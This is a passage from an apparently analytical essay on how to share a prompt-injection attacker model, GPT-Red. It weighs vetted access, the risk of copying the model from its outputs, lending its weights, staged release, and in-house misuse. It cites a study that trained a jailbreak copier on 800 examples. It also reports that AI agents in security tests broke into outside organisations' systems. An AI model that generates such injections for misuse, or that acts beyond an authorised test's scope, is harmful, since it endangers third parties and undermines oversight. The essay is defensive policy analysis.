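Researchers developing a new defence often need more than a report, because they have to see how attacks adapt to it. The model's owner could let them submit scenarios and receive the injections it generates. This is a form of structured access, in which selected people can use a model under set conditions without getting its weights.

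Developers already share models that are good at conventional hacking with selected users only. In 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. That September, Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI therefore accepts a risk of misuse with Astra that it has so far avoided with GPT-Red. These arrangements are too recent to show how well vetting prevents misuse.

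The main danger of query access is distillation, in which a user saves the attacker's injections and trains another model to write similar ones. The copy may be weaker than the original, but the user can run it privately and will still have it after their account is closed.

A copy of an attacker may need few training examples. In *KDA*, Liang, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 13 billion weights on 800 jailbreaks, three quarters of them from three existing attack programs and the rest from GPT-4o. Against the small Llama 2 chat model, the copy succeeded on 88.5% of harmful requests. Two of the programs it had learned from succeeded on 7.5% and 0.5%, and the best of the 16 comparison methods succeeded on 34.5%.

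The comparison may overstate how well the copy did, because it had up to 120 attempts at each request, while the results for the other methods came from an earlier benchmark that may have allowed fewer. The copy also succeeded only 4.5% of the time against Claude 2.1, the most resistant target. These results are for jailbreaks on models from 2023, so they give no reliable estimate of how many injections someone would need to copy GPT-Red. But they suggest the number could be in the hundreds or thousands rather than millions.

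People have copied general models on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures are Anthropic's own. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, two accounts could collect a set as large as the one Liang and colleagues used. A limit that would hinder someone copying all of Claude's coding ability might therefore do little to stop someone copying a narrow skill such as writing injections.

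A programme for vetted researchers would have far fewer users, so its owner could watch each one closely. Suppose each researcher may collect 20 injections a week. One dishonest researcher would need 40 weeks to collect 800, but ten who pooled their results would need only four. The owner would therefore have to look for similar requests across accounts as well as limit each account.

Someone who copies GPT-Red from its finished injections alone would miss some of what makes it strong, because GPT-Red tests its attacks on the target and revises them. But even a copy that only occasionally succeeded against a robust model could serve as a starting point for further training, though nobody has published a test of this.

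An attacker's owner can reduce leaks by having researchers submit their defences for testing instead of giving them the attacks. The owner would run the attacker against each defence and return success rates with a few example attacks. That would be enough to expose a weak defence, but not to study everything the attacker can do.

Researchers also need a safe harbour from the company whose model they attack. Without one, the company could close their accounts or take legal action, as *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains.

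### Lending the weights

A government institute or independent evaluator that borrowed GPT-Red's weights could run the attacker against many companies' agents and publish comparable results. It could also check OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and retrain GPT-Red against Claude or Gemini to make comparisons between companies fairer.

There seems to be no public example of a developer lending out an attacker's weights. The closest precedents are Gray Swan's decision to give both institutes its full data and CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI found two new flaws in the agent. OpenAI reports that, under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. A government team can evidently find serious problems when a developer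 gives it access, but in this case CAISI had access to the target and supplied the attacks itself.

Lending the model also creates a second copy that someone could steal. The institute could avoid holding a copy by sending its staff to work on the owner's machines. But the owner might then learn about weaknesses in its rivals' agents, so the institute would need to keep its results from the owner.

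### Releasing later, or releasing something weaker

GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with successive OpenAI models, so delaying its release would give companies time to move to models that resist it better. The delay would protect only the companies that moved, and only until criminals retrained the published attacker.

OpenAI delayed publishing the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published the smallest of four versions, with about 124 million weights, in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, it worked with several universities to study possible misuse. When it published the largest version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

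That outcome doesn't show that the delay worked. The delay may have given people time to prepare, but GPT-2 may also never have been very dangerous, and outsiders had built a copy before the delay ended. Releasing a model in stages lets its owner stop if the early stages cause harm, but this would be harder with an attacker model because its misuse is so difficult to detect.

A developer could instead release a weaker attacker and keep its best one private. OpenAI trained weaker precursors before GPT-Red, so it may have one it could release. But if these also began as commercial models, publishing them would give competitors a version of OpenAI's main product. A university that trained its attacker from a public model doesn't have this problem.

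Defenders could use a weak attacker model to find the most vulnerable agents, but an agent that passes the test may still fail against a better attacker. The transfer results from Gray Swan's competition suggest that criminals would rarely succeed against strong models with attacks developed against weak ones. However, the attacks in the competition were fixed texts, and a criminal can retrain an attacker model. The safest attacker to release is one that people could already build from public code at about the same cost.

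### Objections to choosing who gets access

Vetting tends to favour large firms. OpenAI offers its managed service to enterprise customers, and a company with lawyers and a security department can pass checks that a two-person start-up would fail, though the start-up may need the help more. An owner could make vetting fairer by asking for less proof when it shares less. A small firm that wanted a hosted test that returns findings might only have to show that it controls the agent, while anyone who wanted the injections themselves would face stricter checks.

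Vetted users can also leak what they receive, as the pirated copies of Cobalt Strike show. Anthropic lists security research programmes among the routes most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. A programme offering access to a strong attacker would be an obvious target for the same fraud. The damage should still be smaller than with leaked software, because the owner can cut off a dishonest user's access.

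A harder problem is that the company controlling access may be judging its own product. OpenAI sells agents, and it is buying Promptfoo, which makes testing tools. OpenAI says more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust those tools. Its rules also let it decide who may use its service to examine third-party code. In theory, it could make its rivals' flaws easier to find than its own. There is no evidence that it has done so, and it promises to keep developing Promptfoo as open source, so customers can still run tests without OpenAI's permission.

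Gray Swan also has an interest in the results, since it sells testing and protection to the kinds of companies it measures. Laboratories sponsored its competition, Anthropic proposed it, and an Anthropic model ranked as the most robust. But the organisers hid the models' names from the contestants, which makes it unlikely that contestants held back against a model they favoured, and they gave the full data to two government institutes that can check the results. The owner of an attacker could take similar steps. It could also let an outside panel decide who gets access, so that it couldn't easily turn away a critic or a competitor.

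### The risks of keeping an attacker in-house

An owner that refuses all of these options still has a dangerous model to guard. If someone stole GPT-Red's weights, criminals would have a tool that no outside defender had tested against. The owner might not notice the theft, or might be slow to admit it. Keeping a single copy makes theft less likely but leaves everyone else less prepared if it happens. The owner could reduce that danger by giving other developers sample attacks or a detection filter in advance.

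Employees could also misuse the attacker. Wallace and colleagues want OpenAI's staff to use GPT-Red in many ways, and the more people use it, the more could aim it at targets of their own. During training, automatic checks rejected attacks that went beyond what the scenario allowed, but such checks can't stop an employee who writes their own scenario. Recording every run and requiring a second person to approve new targets would make misuse harder to hide.

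Even an authorised test can reach systems that nobody agreed to include. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in their security tests had broken into outside organisations' systems. Isolating the attacker model isn't enough, because the agent it hijacks may have its own internet connection. If that agent can send real email, an injection that copies itself could spread outside the laboratory. The target agent therefore also needs simulated accounts and websites, and any test on a live system needs the consent of everyone whose systems the agent can reach.
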